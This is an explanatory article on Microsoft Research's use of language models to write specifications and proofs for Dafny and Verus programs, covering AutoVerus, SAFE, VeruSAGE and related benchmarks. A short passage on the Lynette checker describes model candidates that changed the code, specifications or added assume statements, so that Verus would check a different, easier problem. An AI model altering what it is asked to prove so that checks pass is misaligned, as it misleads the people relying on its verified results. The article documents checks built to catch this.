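# Microsoft Research's work on language models that write formally verified code in Verus and Dafny

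## How Dafny and Verus prove a program correct

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a precise statement of what it must do, on every possible input. For decades it was work for specialists, because proving a program correct usually takes far more effort than writing it. Since 2022, researchers at Microsoft Research and several universities have used language models to do part of that work. Much of their research uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, or Verus, a proof checker for the widely used language Rust.

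Language models can write code faster than people can review it. *AutoVerus* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a system that uses language models to write Verus proofs, cites a survey in which more than 60% of professional developers used AI assistants, but two thirds of them did not trust AI-generated code. Tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try, whereas a proof covers every possible input, which for a function of a single 64-bit integer means about 18 billion billion. The programmer Will Crichton, who used AI heavily for the proofs in *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean* (2026), thinks AI is behind the current interest in verification because it is finding many bugs and making formal methods easier to take up.

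### From annotated code to a verdict

A verified program consists of executable code, a specification, and proof annotations. The specification states what the code must do, independently of how it does it. It usually does so through a precondition (keyword `requires`), which must hold when a function is called, and a postcondition (`ensures`), which must hold when it returns. Proof annotations are hints that help the verifier finish the proof. Specifications and proof annotations together make up the ghost code. The verifier uses this code, but the compiler erases it, so it adds no overhead when the program runs.

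The official Verus guide includes a function, `octuple`, that multiplies a signed 8-bit integer by eight by doubling it three times. Such an integer can hold only values from −128 to 127, so Verus reports a possible overflow and rejects the function. A precondition that the input `x` is at least −16 and less than 16 removes the error. But a caller that asserts `octuple(10) == 80` still gets an error, even though the function does return 80. Verus checks each function separately, using only the specifications of the functions it calls, and `octuple` has no postcondition yet. Adding the postcondition that the result equals `8 * x` allows Verus to prove the assertion. An error from the verifier therefore means that it could not prove a property, which may still be true.

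The verifier translates the code, the specification and the annotations into a logical formula called a verification condition, which is true only if the code meets its specification. It passes the formula to an SMT solver, a program that automatically reasons about logical formulas. Dafny and Verus both use Z3. *Verus* (Lattuada, Hance and colleagues, 2023) describes the query as a search for a counterexample, in which the solver looks for values that would make the verification condition false. If the solver answers "unsat", no such values exist and the function is verified. Otherwise, the verifier reports an error at the line where the proof failed.

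The solver does a lot of reasoning that the user never sees. Xie and Wang (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?*, printed Z3's proof for a function of about 30 lines that replaces the last element of one list with the contents of another. The proof ran to 10,003 lines, and about 82% of it was low-level reasoning, such as steps showing that a term equals itself. The solver usually cannot do induction unaided, which means proving that a fact holds in a first case and carries over from each case to the next. Proofs about loops and recursive definitions need induction, and most proof annotations exist to supply it.

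### A worked example: counting digits

Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a function that counts the digits in a string. Its specification begins with a recursive definition, `cnt_dig`, which looks like a program but is pure mathematics:

- The count for an empty sequence is 0.
- The count for any other sequence is the count for the sequence without its last character, plus 1 if that last character is a digit and plus 0 if it is not.

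The definition also has a `decreases` clause, which names a quantity that must shrink at each recursive call, here the length of the sequence. Verus requires this because a recursive definition that never terminates can introduce a contradiction. If *f*(*n*) could be defined as *f*(*n*) + 1, then 0 would equal 1 and everything would be provable.

The executable function uses a loop instead. In simplified notation, where `text[0..i]` stands for the first `i` characters, it looks like this:

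```
fn count_digits(text) -> ret
    ensures ret == cnt_dig(text)        // postcondition
{
    count = 0;  i = 0;
    while i < text.len()
        invariant
            i <= text.len(),            // (a)
            count <= i,                 // (b)
            count == cnt_dig(text[0..i])   // (c)
    {
        if text[i] is a digit { count += 1; }
        i += 1;
        assert(text[0..i-1] == text[0..i].drop_last());
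    }
    assert(text == text[0..i]);
    count
}
```

The postcondition requires the loop to return the same number as the recursive definition. Because the text may have any length, the verifier cannot prove this by running the loop, so it relies on loop invariants, which are statements that are true before the loop starts and after every pass. Verus checks that each invariant holds at the start, and that if the invariants are true before a pass, they are still true after it. This is induction on the number of passes, with the programmer supplying the invariants. After the loop, the verifier can use only the invariants and the fact that the loop condition is false to reason about the variables the loop has changed.

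The proof relies mainly on invariant (c). Before the first pass, `count` and `i` are 0 and the prefix is empty, so the two sides of the invariant are equal. Each pass extends the prefix by one character and adds 1 to `count` exactly when that character is a digit, which matches the recursive step of `cnt_dig`. When the loop stops, `i` is at least the length of the text, and by invariant (a) it is no greater, so `i` equals the length. The prefix is then the whole text, so invariant (c) implies the postcondition.

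Invariant (b), that `count` is at most `i`, rules out overflow. The variable `count` has a fixed width, and Verus requires a proof that `count += 1` never exceeds the largest value it can hold. Inside the loop, `i` is less than the length of the text, which fits in the same integer type, so if `count` is at most `i`, `count + 1` also fits. Invariant (c) implies the same bound, but deriving it would take a separate induction to show that a sequence never contains more digits than characters. Very ordinary code can require overflow proofs like this. Crichton, building a compact set data structure, could not round a division up with the usual `(d + 63) / 64`, because the sum overflows when `d` is less than 63 below the maximum.

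The two `assert` statements supply facts about sequences. The solver must prove a Verus `assert` before the program runs and can then use it in the rest of the proof, whereas Rust's own `assert!` is checked at run time. The one inside the loop states that dropping the last character of the new prefix gives the old prefix. The solver needs this fact to connect the recursive definition, which drops the last character, to the invariant, which refers to prefixes. The `assert` after the loop states that the prefix of full length is the text itself. Verus leaves many axioms about sequences switched off to keep its queries small, and asserting this equality activates the relevant ones.

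Harder programs also need lemmas, which are separate proofs that the main proof can use. To show that a function computing Fibonacci numbers does not overflow, Lattuada and colleagues had to prove that the sequence never decreases. They wrote that proof as a recursive ghost function, in which the recursive call serves as the induction hypothesis.

`cnt_dig` is essentially a second implementation, so the proof shows little more than that two programs agree, though the recursive version is easier to check by eye. Other specifications define the answer without giving a way to compute it. In *Dafny*, for example, Leino specifies the integer square root *r* of *n* by requiring only that *r*² ≤ *n* < (*r* + 1)².

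### Dafny and Verus compared

Dafny is the older of the two. Rustan Leino published it at Microsoft Research in 2010 as a standalone language with built-in specifications and ghost variables. The verifier translates a program into an intermediate language called Boogie, and another tool uses that translation to generate the formulas for Z3. The 2010 version could verify programs but had no compiler to run them. Dafny now compiles to C#, Java, JavaScript, Go and Python, and companies use it in production. Amazon Web Services spent four years building a new authorization engine with it, to replace one that handles a billion requests per second, according to *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization*.

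Verus verifies Rust code, and its specifications and proofs also use Rust syntax. The choice of Rust matters most for how Verus handles memory. In many languages, two variables may refer to the same data, so a change through one can silently alter the other. Dafny handles this by modelling memory as one large map from objects and fields to values, and by having each method declare which objects it may modify. Rust's type system already prevents most of these problems because, as *VerusBelt* (Hance, Elbeheiry and colleagues, 2026) explains, data can have several references or be open to change, but never both at once. Verus relies on the compiler to check this rule, so it can leave memory out of most of its formulas.

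*Verus* (Lattuada, Hance and colleagues, 2024) reports that Verus verified a doubly linked list in 1.15 seconds, compared with 28.11 seconds for Dafny. The team also ported part of IronKV, a distributed storage system already verified in Dafny, to Verus. Verification time on one core fell from 445 seconds to 41, and the proof shrank from about 8,100 lines to 4,500. Verus's own developers made these comparisons, and for IronKV they had a finished proof to learn from, so hindsight probably explains some of the drop in proof length. It is a weaker explanation for the drop in solver time, because the queries sent to Z3 were about 95% smaller.

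Verus gains some of this speed by automating less. When a formula applies to all *x*, the solver chooses which values of *x* to try by matching patterns called triggers. Dafny tends to choose broad triggers, which complete more proofs without help but can produce so many cases in large projects that the solver times out. Verus chooses as few triggers as it can, so the user has to write more hints. A language model therefore has more annotations to get right in Verus, but Verus often checks a function in about a second, so a system can try many candidates.

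Dafny and Verus leave most of the proof steps to the solver, whereas in a step-by-step prover such as Lean, the user writes a series of commands that each transform the remaining goal. Relying on the solver usually means less writing, but Yang and colleagues point out that a failed attempt gives little indication of how close it came to a proof.

### What a proof takes for granted

Every proof has a trusted base, which is everything it assumes to be correct. For Verus, the 2024 paper by Lattuada and colleagues lists the top-level specification, the verifier, the solvers and the Rust compiler. The base also includes any unproved code. For example, programmers can mark a function so that Verus accepts its specification and ignores its body, which is common for input and output. An `assume` statement also makes the solver accept a claim without proof. After `assume(false)`, Verus will confirm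 that 2 + 2 = 5, so a finished proof should contain no `assume` statements.

Hance and colleagues gave the first proof that a significant subset of Verus's type system is sound. They used an idealized model of Rust and checked the proof in Rocq, another step-by-step prover. They did not verify Verus's implementation, and Verus still relies on unproved axioms about common library types such as `Vec`, the list type that `count_digits` takes as its input.

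Proof annotations other than `assume` are outside the trusted base because the verifier checks them, which makes writing them a good job for a language model. If a model proposes the false invariant that `count` equals `i` for `count_digits`, the check fails because a non-digit character breaks the invariant. An invariant that is true but useless leaves the postcondition unproved. If the verifier is correct, a bad annotation can waste time but cannot get a wrong program accepted, so nobody needs to read the proof or know who wrote it.

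The verifier can't tell whether a specification is right, because it has nothing to compare the specification with. If the postcondition of `count_digits` said only that the result is no larger than the length of the text, a function that always returns 0 would pass. If one model wrote both the specification and the code, and left the character "0" out of the digits in both, the code would pass but miscount any text containing that character. *How GUMBO Contracts are Translated to Verus Contracts*, part of the documentation for HAMR, a toolchain that generates Verus specifications, says that a mistaken specification "verifies just as cleanly as a correct one". It recommends concrete test cases to check that a specification means what engineers think it means.

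### Who does the work

Shuvendu Lahiri leads the Trusted AI-assisted Programming project at Microsoft Research. Much of the project concerns specifications, especially what Lahiri calls intent formalization, which means translating what a user informally wants into specifications that a machine can check. The project also covers proof automation, including ranking the loop invariants that language models propose.

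The Verus work is a related Microsoft Research project, *Practical, High-Performance Verification in Rust*. Chris Hawblitzel and Jacob Lorch helped create Verus with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, ETH Zurich, VMware Research and elsewhere. Shan Lu, who also holds a post at the University of Chicago, works with them on getting language models to write the proofs. The two projects overlap in *AutoVerus*, which Lahiri, Hawblitzel, Lorch and Lu wrote with first author Chenyuan Yang of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and others from Columbia University, the University of California, Irvine, the University of Toronto and Microsoft Research Asia.

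## Turning a request into a specification and testing it

A verifier needs a specification to check code against, and most software has none. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) argues that this absence is a key bottleneck for reliable AI-written code. Verification tools have matured over decades and language models write code fluently, but neither helps until someone states precisely what the code should do.

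Lahiri's example is the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list [1,2,3,2,4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1,2,3,4], or removing every number that repeats, which gives [1,3,4]. A human programmer might ask which result the client wants, but a language model typically writes correct code for the first reading, so a user who meant the second gets a program that looks right but does the wrong thing. The problem is much older than AI, but Lahiri thinks AI makes it worse because users of coding agents often never read the code.

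A postcondition can settle the ambiguity. Lahiri gives two Python assertions for the second reading: every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result. Together they reject [1,2,3,4], because 2 occurs twice in the input. But they accept [1,1,3,4], since neither assertion limits how often a number may appear in the result. Even an expert's two-line specification can accept a wrong result, so specifications need testing too.

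### Four kinds of specification

Intent formalization, as Lahiri uses the term, covers four kinds of specification, which differ in how much behavior they constrain and how much work they take.

| Kind | How to check it | When it is worth the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tests: an input and its expected output | Run the code on those inputs | Almost always, especially where a request has two plausible readings |
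| Runtime contracts: assertions in ordinary code | Evaluate them each time the program runs | When stopping with an error is better than returning a wrong answer |
| Logical contracts: specifications in Dafny or Verus | Prove them for all inputs | When a rare failure would cost more than writing the proof |
| Domain-specific languages: complete descriptions in a specialized notation | Generate the code from the description | When many programs do the same narrow job |

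Tests and runtime contracts work in any mainstream language, so teams can adopt them immediately. But a runtime contract slows the program down and catches an error only when some input triggers it. A logical contract avoids both problems but usually needs proof annotations. Teams can also combine these approaches, for example by testing a postcondition before trying to prove it.

3DGen, a Microsoft system from 2025, benefits from using a domain-specific language. Its AI agents translate the prose of internet standards into 3D, a language for describing binary data formats, and a tool called EverParse compiles each description into a provably correct parser. Lahiri reports that 3DGen has produced verified parsers for 20 network formats, including DNS and QUIC.

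### Getting specifications from a language model

Microsoft's early evidence that models can write useful specifications comes from work on runtime contracts. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the open model StarChat plain-language descriptions of 164 Python functions. When prompted for simple properties, GPT-4 wrote at least one postcondition that passed all the tests for 158 of the functions. Many of these postconditions were weak. Nearly half of those the team classified included a type check on the result, and type checks caught only 14% of the bugs GPT-3.5 had made when writing the functions. Postconditions that equated part of the result with another expression caught 82%.

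The team then tried Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects. A postcondition counted as catching a bug if it passed every test on the repaired code and failed at least one on the buggy code. GPT-4 and StarChat together caught 64 of 525 bugs, or about one in eight, using two prompts each and ten attempts per function with each prompt. The best combination of model and prompt, GPT-4 with the buggy code in its prompt, caught 47 bugs, or 9%, but only 39% of its postconditions compiled and passed the tests on the repaired code. A developer looking for an unknown bug would have no repaired code to compare with, so they would have to sort real warnings from false alarms.

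Dafny is harder for a model because far less Dafny code exists to learn from. *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2024) was the first study of models writing verified Dafny from plain-language tasks. It was done outside Microsoft, by three researchers at the University of California, Irvine, and James Noble in New Zealand. Dafny began at Microsoft Research, but Amazon's Automated Reasoning group now supports its development. Microsoft's contribution here is a method for testing specifications, which Lahiri tried on the Irvine team's programs.

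Misu and colleagues drew their tasks from MBPP, a set of beginner-level Python problems. They wrote verified Dafny solutions to 50 tasks by hand, which took about 220 hours, and kept another 178 for testing. The simplest of their three prompts gave only the task description, and another added the method's signature and three tests. The most elaborate prompt had two stages. The model first drafted a signature and postconditions, and the team's software used the draft to find five similar hand-written solutions. The model then saw those solutions, with step-by-step explanations, before writing its own. GPT-4 had five attempts at each task, with these results out of 178:

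| Prompt | Verified | Verified, with a postcondition | Verified, with a postcondition that reviewers called strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 104 | 56 | 34 |
| Signature and tests added | 95 | 30 | 18 |
| Similar solutions added | 114 | 114 | 103 |

The elaborate prompt barely changed how many of GPT-4's methods passed the verifier, but it tripled the number with strong postconditions, from 34 to 103, or 58% of the tasks. Of the 104 verified methods that GPT-4 wrote from the description, 48 had no postcondition, and a method that guarantees nothing about its result is trivially correct. In another eight cases, GPT-4 misunderstood the task and proved the wrong property. With the elaborate prompt, Google's PaLM-2 produced 35 methods with strong postconditions.

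The 50 hand-written solutions and GPT-4's 103 make up the MBPP-DFY-153 dataset. When Yang and colleagues looked for proof tasks for AutoVerus, they found that 67 of the 153 programs need no proof annotations. The dataset is therefore better for studying specifications than for measuring how well a model writes proofs.

### Testing a specification that cannot run

Two of the Irvine researchers read every verified method and labeled its postconditions strong, weak or wrong. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) proposed a calculation to assess postconditions. The calculation needs no implementation, only tests that each pair an input *i* with a correct output *o*.

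A sound specification accepts every input-output pair in the tests. Completeness is |*T*₂| / |*T*₁|, the share of altered outputs that the specification rejects, where *T*₁ is the set of pairs (*i*, *o*′) with an altered output and *T*₂ is the rejected subset. The postcondition `true` is sound for any tests, but its completeness is 0. Lahiri's program makes up to five alterations per test. It flips true and false, adds or subtracts a random number from 1 to 10, changes or appends a character in a string, or drops or inserts an array element.

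Endres and colleagues could score Python assertions by running them. A Dafny postcondition may make a claim about all integers, or use ghost code that the compiler erases, so no program can run it. Lahiri uses the verifier instead:

1. Keep the method's signature and specification, and delete its body.
2. In a new body, tell Dafny to assume that the inputs equal those in the test.
3. Set the result to the expected output and run the verifier. If Dafny proves the postcondition, the specification accepts the pair.
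4. Once the specification has accepted every pair, substitute an altered output and run the verifier again. A failed proof counts as a rejection.

Counting failures this way is risky because a failed proof does not normally show that a property is false. Lahiri conjectures that a failure nearly always does show this here, since the query differs by only one concrete value from one the solver has just proved. Any exceptions inflate the completeness score.

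The method exposed a gap in GPT-4's specification for finding the common elements of two arrays, `a` and `b`. In simplified notation, it has two clauses:

```
for every number x:          x in result  ==>  x in both a and b
for any two positions i, j:  result[i] and result[j] differ
```

The first clause requires every number in the result to be in both arrays, and the second rules out repeats. To illustrate with smaller numbers than Lahiri's, the correct output for the inputs [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] is [2,3]. The table compares GPT-4's version with one that keeps the second clause but replaces the one-way implication `==>` with `<==>` ("if and only if").

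| Output | One-way implication | If and only if |
|---|---|---|
| [2,3], the right output | accepts | accepts |
| [] | accepts | rejects |
| [2] | accepts | rejects |
| [2,2] | rejects | rejects |
| [2,5] | rejects | rejects |
| Completeness | 2/4 = 0.5 | 4/4 = 1 |

The one-way version accepts outputs with elements missing because it doesn't require the result to contain anything. "If and only if" adds the requirement that every common element appear in the result. The clause against repeats is still necessary, because without it the specification would accept [2,3,3]. None of the four altered outputs would reveal that this clause was missing, since [2,2] also lacks the 3 and would be rejected anyway. A specification can therefore get a full score by rejecting the alterations that were tried and still accept other wrong outputs.

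In Lahiri's test, the arrays were [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10]. GPT-4's specification scored 0.6 because it accepted [4] and [5] as well as the right output, [4,5]. The Irvine reviewers had labeled it strong. Lahiri found at least two more weak specifications that they had labeled strong. One, for the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, required only that the result be no smaller than any difference, so an answer that was far too large would pass. Another, for removing one array's elements from a second array, allowed the result to leave out elements that should have stayed. The two reviewers missed these gaps even though they agreed on almost all their labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94. The 58% success rate is therefore probably a little high.

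Three more specifications labeled strong failed the soundness check because the Irvine team had miscopied the tests. One test gave the cube of 5 as 25. (Lahiri's 2026 article counts two copying errors, but the 2024 paper names three tasks.) A failed check shows that a test and a specification conflict, but a person still has to find out which is wrong.

Otherwise the scores mostly matched the labels, with strong specifications above 0.66 and weak ones below. However, Lahiri's prototype could check only 64 of the 153 specifications. Many of the others failed because a simple script could not parse them, which is easy to fix. A deeper problem is that checking a specification on one value can be harder for the solver than proving a program correct for all values. An inductive proof unfolds a recursive definition such as `cnt_dig`, from the digit-counting example, only a little, but checking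 a ten-character string means unfolding it about ten times, and Dafny limits the unfolding. Likewise, to confirm that 97 is prime, the solver must consider every smaller number as a possible divisor.

Microsoft researchers have since used the two measures to filter training data for SAFE, a system that trains models to write Verus proofs.

### Asking the user

The measures need correct outputs, and ultimately only the user can say what those are. Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022) introduced a tool for this, TiCoder, in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every candidate. It then asks the user about the test that divides the candidates most evenly, so that either answer eliminates many of them. For a function that should recognize two lowercase words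 joined by an underscore, it might ask whether the function should accept "aa_bb_cc". If the user says no, TiCoder discards every candidate that accepts the string.

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of TiCoder with 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from universities. For each of three small Python tasks, participants had to find the one correct program among five, where the four faulty ones were written by GPT-3.5-turbo. They judged the code correctly 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% with it, after marking two tests as pass or fail. With TiCoder, they also reported less mental effort and took no longer.

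In another version of TiCoder, participants typed the expected output themselves. This version reached 64%, a gain that was not statistically significant. One test concerned the smallest number missing from [1,2,4,6], counting from 0. Everyone who saw the answer 0 correctly accepted it, but half of those who had to type an answer wrote 3. After a wrong answer, TiCoder discards every correct program.

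The 84% comes from only 15 judgments, and the researchers had picked tests that each eliminated one or two of the five candidates. The study therefore shows that good tests help people choose, but it doesn't measure how often a model will propose them. A larger experiment used a reference solution in place of the user, and a single pass-or-fail answer from it raised GPT-4-32k's accuracy on MBPP from 67% to 82%. Fakhoury and colleagues call such results an upper bound, since real users make mistakes.

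### Tests as a stand-in for intent

Researchers at Stanford and TU Wien argue in *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* that no finite set of tests can separate correct code from code that is merely plausible. Testing the specification seems to have the same weakness, and it matters more there, because if the tests miss a fault, the verifier will go on to prove that the code matches the faulty specification on every input.

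Lahiri accepts that tests are only a proxy. Because only the user can say whether a specification is correct, he suggests combining imperfect signals: tests with altered outputs, questions to the user where those tests are inconclusive, and comparisons between code, comments and formal annotations. The checks are worth running because they take little effort and found gaps that careful readers had missed, but a high score does not prove that the specification is right.

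He also concedes that good tests and good alterations are hard to get. A specification that accepts a few correct outputs may still reject another. The altered outputs should resemble mistakes that people and models make, and adding a random number to an answer does this only crudely. The 2023 postcondition study suggests that the kind of mistake matters. With the simple prompt, GPT-4's postconditions caught 52% of all the faulty programs in the test set, but only 40% of those in which GPT-3.5 had made an error without being told to.

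Most of this research also concerns small functions that take an input and return an output. Lahiri asks what a postcondition would mean for a machine-learning pipeline, or for code that responds to events. Programmers mostly change existing software, so a specification must also cover what should stay the same. TiCoder's approach takes a lot of computation for large programs, because it depends on generating many complete candidates.

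In *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests*, Swamy and Lahiri (2026) use small tests to find and automatically repair specification gaps in AutoCLRS, a set of textbook algorithms that AI agents formalized. In *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) split a request into separate requirements and generate tests for each, so that a failed test shows which clause needs repair. With Claude Opus 4.5, their system scored 86.6% on a benchmark for writing specifications in Lean.

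Microsoft has also applied AI to real software, using tests instead of proofs. In *DeepTest*, Fakhoury, Chakraborty and colleagues describe AI agents that infer specifications from standards documents, comments and code, then write tests to check them. The team has found and fixed dozens of bugs this way. In MSQuic, Microsoft's 200,000-line implementation of the QUIC network protocol, DeepTest found that the code checked whether a required connection identifier was present but never compared its value with the right one. That bug causes no crash, so finding it depends on knowing what the standard requires. The team hopes eventually to formalize the parts of these specifications it can and pass them to proof tools. For Dafny, Wesselink et al. (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, combine a model's help with empirical checks and human supervision to verify large programs.

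## Generating the proof in Verus

Once a specification exists, someone has to write proof annotations until Verus accepts the code. AutoVerus automates only this step. It can add loop invariants, `assert` statements and lemmas to a Rust function, but it may not change the function's code or specification. For `count_digits`, it would have to supply the three invariants and the two `assert` statements.

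When Microsoft's team built AutoVerus, Verus was about three years old and fewer than ten GitHub projects used it, so models had few examples to learn from. Instead of training a model, Yang and colleagues therefore asked several of Verus's creators how they write proofs and turned the answers into prompts for GPT-4o. Each prompt, called an agent, handles one narrow task, and the agents work in three phases.

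### Three phases of writing a proof

In the first phase, GPT-4o writes only loop invariants. It is prompted to give the initial value of every variable the loop reads and the new value of every variable the loop writes, and it returns five versions of the annotated program.

Four agents then refine the best version, each looking for a common mistake. The first copies facts from the precondition into every loop, because by default Verus ignores facts from outside a loop when it checks the loop's body. The second adds missing array lengths. The third corrects statements about all elements of an array, and the fourth looks for invariants that are true on some passes through the loop but not on others.

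If the proof still fails, AutoVerus tries to repair it for up to ten rounds. Each round runs Verus, picks one error and calls an agent with instructions for that type of error. Eight common types have their own agents. Failed assertions have a second agent for hard cases, and a general agent handles unusual errors. AutoVerus picks type errors first because the program can't compile with them, then overflow and array-bound errors because Verus won't check other properties of an expression that has one. It keeps a repair if it reduces the number of errors of that type without lowering the number of verified functions. If an error remains after five rounds, AutoVerus deletes the annotation involved.

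On one run, the Fibonacci function took five rounds. The first round deleted an invariant that the list already had *n* entries, which was false because the list has only two before the loop starts. Verus then reported that adding two Fibonacci numbers might overflow. GPT-4o responded with a lemma that the sequence never decreases, which Lattuada and colleagues had also needed in their proof. The last three rounds went into proving that lemma.

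### Checks on the model's output

Between calls to the model, ordinary software selects which candidates to keep. A tool called Lynette rejects any that change the problem. It erases the ghost code and checks that the remaining Rust code matches the original, compares the preconditions and postconditions, and searches for `assume` and similar statements. In the main experiment it rejected 326 of 2,637 candidates (12%). Some of these changes can look harmless. For example, when a loop set a total to 0 on its first pass, GPT-4 tended to move that step before the loop, which would have made Verus check a different program.

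AutoVerus ranks the remaining candidates by the number of functions verified, counting each loop as a function, and breaks ties by the number of errors left. It then tries merging the best candidate with each of the others and keeps any merged version that ranks higher.

In one example, the program has four loops, so a full proof scores (5, 0). Two of GPT-4o's five candidates did not compile. The best of the others scored (4, 2), and a weaker one scored (3, 2). In simplified notation, their combined invariants for the last loop were:

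```
while i < N
    invariant
        N > 0,  i <= N,  sum.len() == 1,
        sum[0] <= N + i,
        for every k from 0 to N-1: b[k] == 1,
        b.len() == N,        // only in the (4, 2) candidate
        N < 1000             // only in the (3, 2) candidate
{
    sum[0] = sum[0] + b[i];
    i = i + 1;
}
```

The (4, 2) candidate had no upper limit on `N`, so Verus could not rule out an overflow in the addition. With `N` below 1,000, `sum[0]` stays below 2,000. The (3, 2) candidate had that limit but did not specify the length of `b`, so Verus could not prove that `b[i]` was within bounds. The merged program includes both conditions and scores (5, 0).

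Houdini, an algorithm from 2001, takes candidates with too many annotations and deletes the ones Verus cannot prove. If some subset of the annotations is a complete proof, Houdini is guaranteed to find it, and the number of Verus runs grows only in proportion to the number of annotations. Merging completed 14 proofs immediately, and Houdini completed 16. AutoVerus proved 12 fewer tasks when the team let the model choose the best candidate instead of using Verus's scores.

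### Results with 2024 models

To test AutoVerus, the team assembled Verus-Bench, a set of 150 small programs, mostly translated from benchmarks in other languages. They left out 88 candidate tasks that Verus could prove without annotations. AutoVerus proved 137 of the 150, with up to three attempts at each. GPT-4o, prompted repeatedly for up to ten minutes per task, proved 67, even though the prompt included the answers to four of the tasks.

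Of the 137 proofs, 78 came from the first phase, 22 from refinement and 37 from repair. The run cost about $37, or 25 cents per task. On a sample of 30 tasks, AutoVerus's structure mattered more than the choice of model. AutoVerus proved 18 with the older GPT-3.5-turbo, while GPT-4o without AutoVerus proved 14.

Six of the 13 failures involved overflow. In one, the program added 64-bit numbers into a 128-bit total. A person had proved this safe with the invariant that the total never exceeds the largest 64-bit value times the number of elements added so far. The model instead tried to prove directly that the total fits in 128 bits, but knowing this after one pass of the loop isn't enough for Verus to prove it after the next. Five more tasks required detailed knowledge of Verus's standard library, and two had logic too complicated for the model.

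SAFE, a Microsoft system presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, trains a model to write proofs instead of giving it written instructions. Lahiri's 2026 article calls it "Auto-Verus", but it is separate from AutoVerus. SAFE started with about 21,000 small Rust programs and filtered their specifications with the two measures described earlier. A model then wrote proofs, and SAFE trained the next version of the model on those that Verus verified. About 10,000 programs ended up with verified proofs.

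### From small programs to real systems

VeriStruct, whose developers include Lahiri and Lu, works on modules that implement data structures. It has to generate specifications and shared invariants as well as proofs, and a planner coordinates these steps. Its test set contains 129 functions in 11 modules.

Whole systems are much harder. For *VeruSAGE*, Yang, Neamtu and colleagues (2025) took 849 proof tasks from eight open-source systems, including two operating-system projects, a storage system and the Anvil controllers for the cluster manager Kubernetes. Each task is to write the proof for one function, given a file with everything the function depends on, including the statements of helper lemmas but not their proofs.

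The average task has 947 lines, compared with 32 in Verus-Bench. Loop invariants make up about 8 of the 10 lines in an average Verus-Bench proof, but only 1 of 50 lines in an average proof here. AutoVerus devotes its first two phases to loop invariants, which probably helps explain why it proved only 20% of these tasks.

The researchers tried two replacements. The "hands-on" system, also called VeruSAGE, adds about 15,600 lines of Python to AutoVerus. Before each step, a planning agent reads the history of failed attempts and chooses a strategy, such as induction or splitting the proof into cases. The system can also accept a change that temporarily adds errors, as often happens when one hard claim is split into several easier ones.

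The "hands-off" design is a general coding agent with a one-paragraph prompt, mostly about what the agent must not change. The agent can run Verus, read the standard library and run a checker for forbidden changes, and it chooses its own next step. The table gives the share of tasks proved and the average cost per task.

| Model | Hands-on | Hands-off |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 41% ($0.67) | 17% ($0.81) |
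| GPT-5 | 55% ($0.52) | 50% ($1.30) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% ($1.72) | 64% ($6.65) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67% ($1.47) | 81% ($5.61) |

Detailed guidance more than doubled o4-mini's success rate but hindered both Claude models. In one memory-allocator task, the system that gave detailed guidance took Sonnet 4.5 through ten small repairs and passed its 20-minute limit just as the proof succeeded. Working freely, the same model wrote 53 lines at once and finished within three tries and two and a half minutes.

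Memorization is unlikely to explain these results. The code of Atmosphere, one of the operating systems, went online in November 2025, after all four models had come out, yet Sonnet 4.5 proved 83% of the Atmosphere tasks. It also completed 33 of 35 proofs that Atmosphere's developers had not finished. Five of the lemmas needed corrected specifications, and human experts confirmed all five corrections. One lemma stated that removing the first element of a sequence leaves no other copy of that element, which is false for [1,1]. Lynette's rule against changing specifications would have blocked these corrections, so a person has to judge when the specification is wrong.

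Sonnet 4.5 did worst on the Anvil controller, where it proved 37% of the tasks. To show that a system never breaks a rule, many of these proofs need a stronger rule that every step preserves, called an inductive invariant. Sonnet 4.5 often failed to find one. In the NRKernel project, the developers had deliberately hidden some definitions and provided lemmas about them instead. The model's output often stated that the definitions were needed, even though the lemmas were enough. Its successful proofs had a median length of 24 lines, compared with 9 for human proofs.

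### What stronger models make unnecessary

For strong models, the fixed sequence of phases now seems unnecessary and may even be harmful. An agent that can run Verus at any point refines and repairs its proofs on its own, and Sonnet 4.5 ran Verus about ten times per task. Agents still need tools, though. With access to the standard library and the checker, Sonnet 4.5 proved 9% more tasks, and GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 each proved about 25% more.

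Work in other proof languages supports this. At Microsoft, AI agents wrote the F* proofs in AutoCLRS, the set of textbook algorithms that Swamy and Lahiri checked for specification gaps. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan and Kan (2026) gave a general coding agent whole lemmas to prove in Coq (now called Rocq), without imposing a strategy. The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about concurrent programs. Iris's own proofs are public, so the agent's model may have seen some of them in training. The agent also proved all 318 lemmas in another set, of which earlier systems had proved about one in eight.

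Guidance still helps cheaper models. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (2026) describes a method that improves an agent system by analyzing its past failures. Applying it to the hands-on system raised o4-mini's score to 58.5%, close to the 59.4% that Sonnet 4 reached hands-off on the same tasks.

Training can also help. Di, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* that training on SAFE's small programs did not prepare a model for large systems. An open model with 32 billion parameters proved 19% of 560 system tasks before this training and 11% afterwards. In their method, VeruSyn, a model writes the program, specification and proof together. It generated 43.2 million programs, some based on examples that experts wrote for each feature in the Verus tutorial. Removing duplicates and failed proofs left 6.9 million verified programs, to which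 the team added 4,557 records of Sonnet 4.5 working through proofs as an agent.

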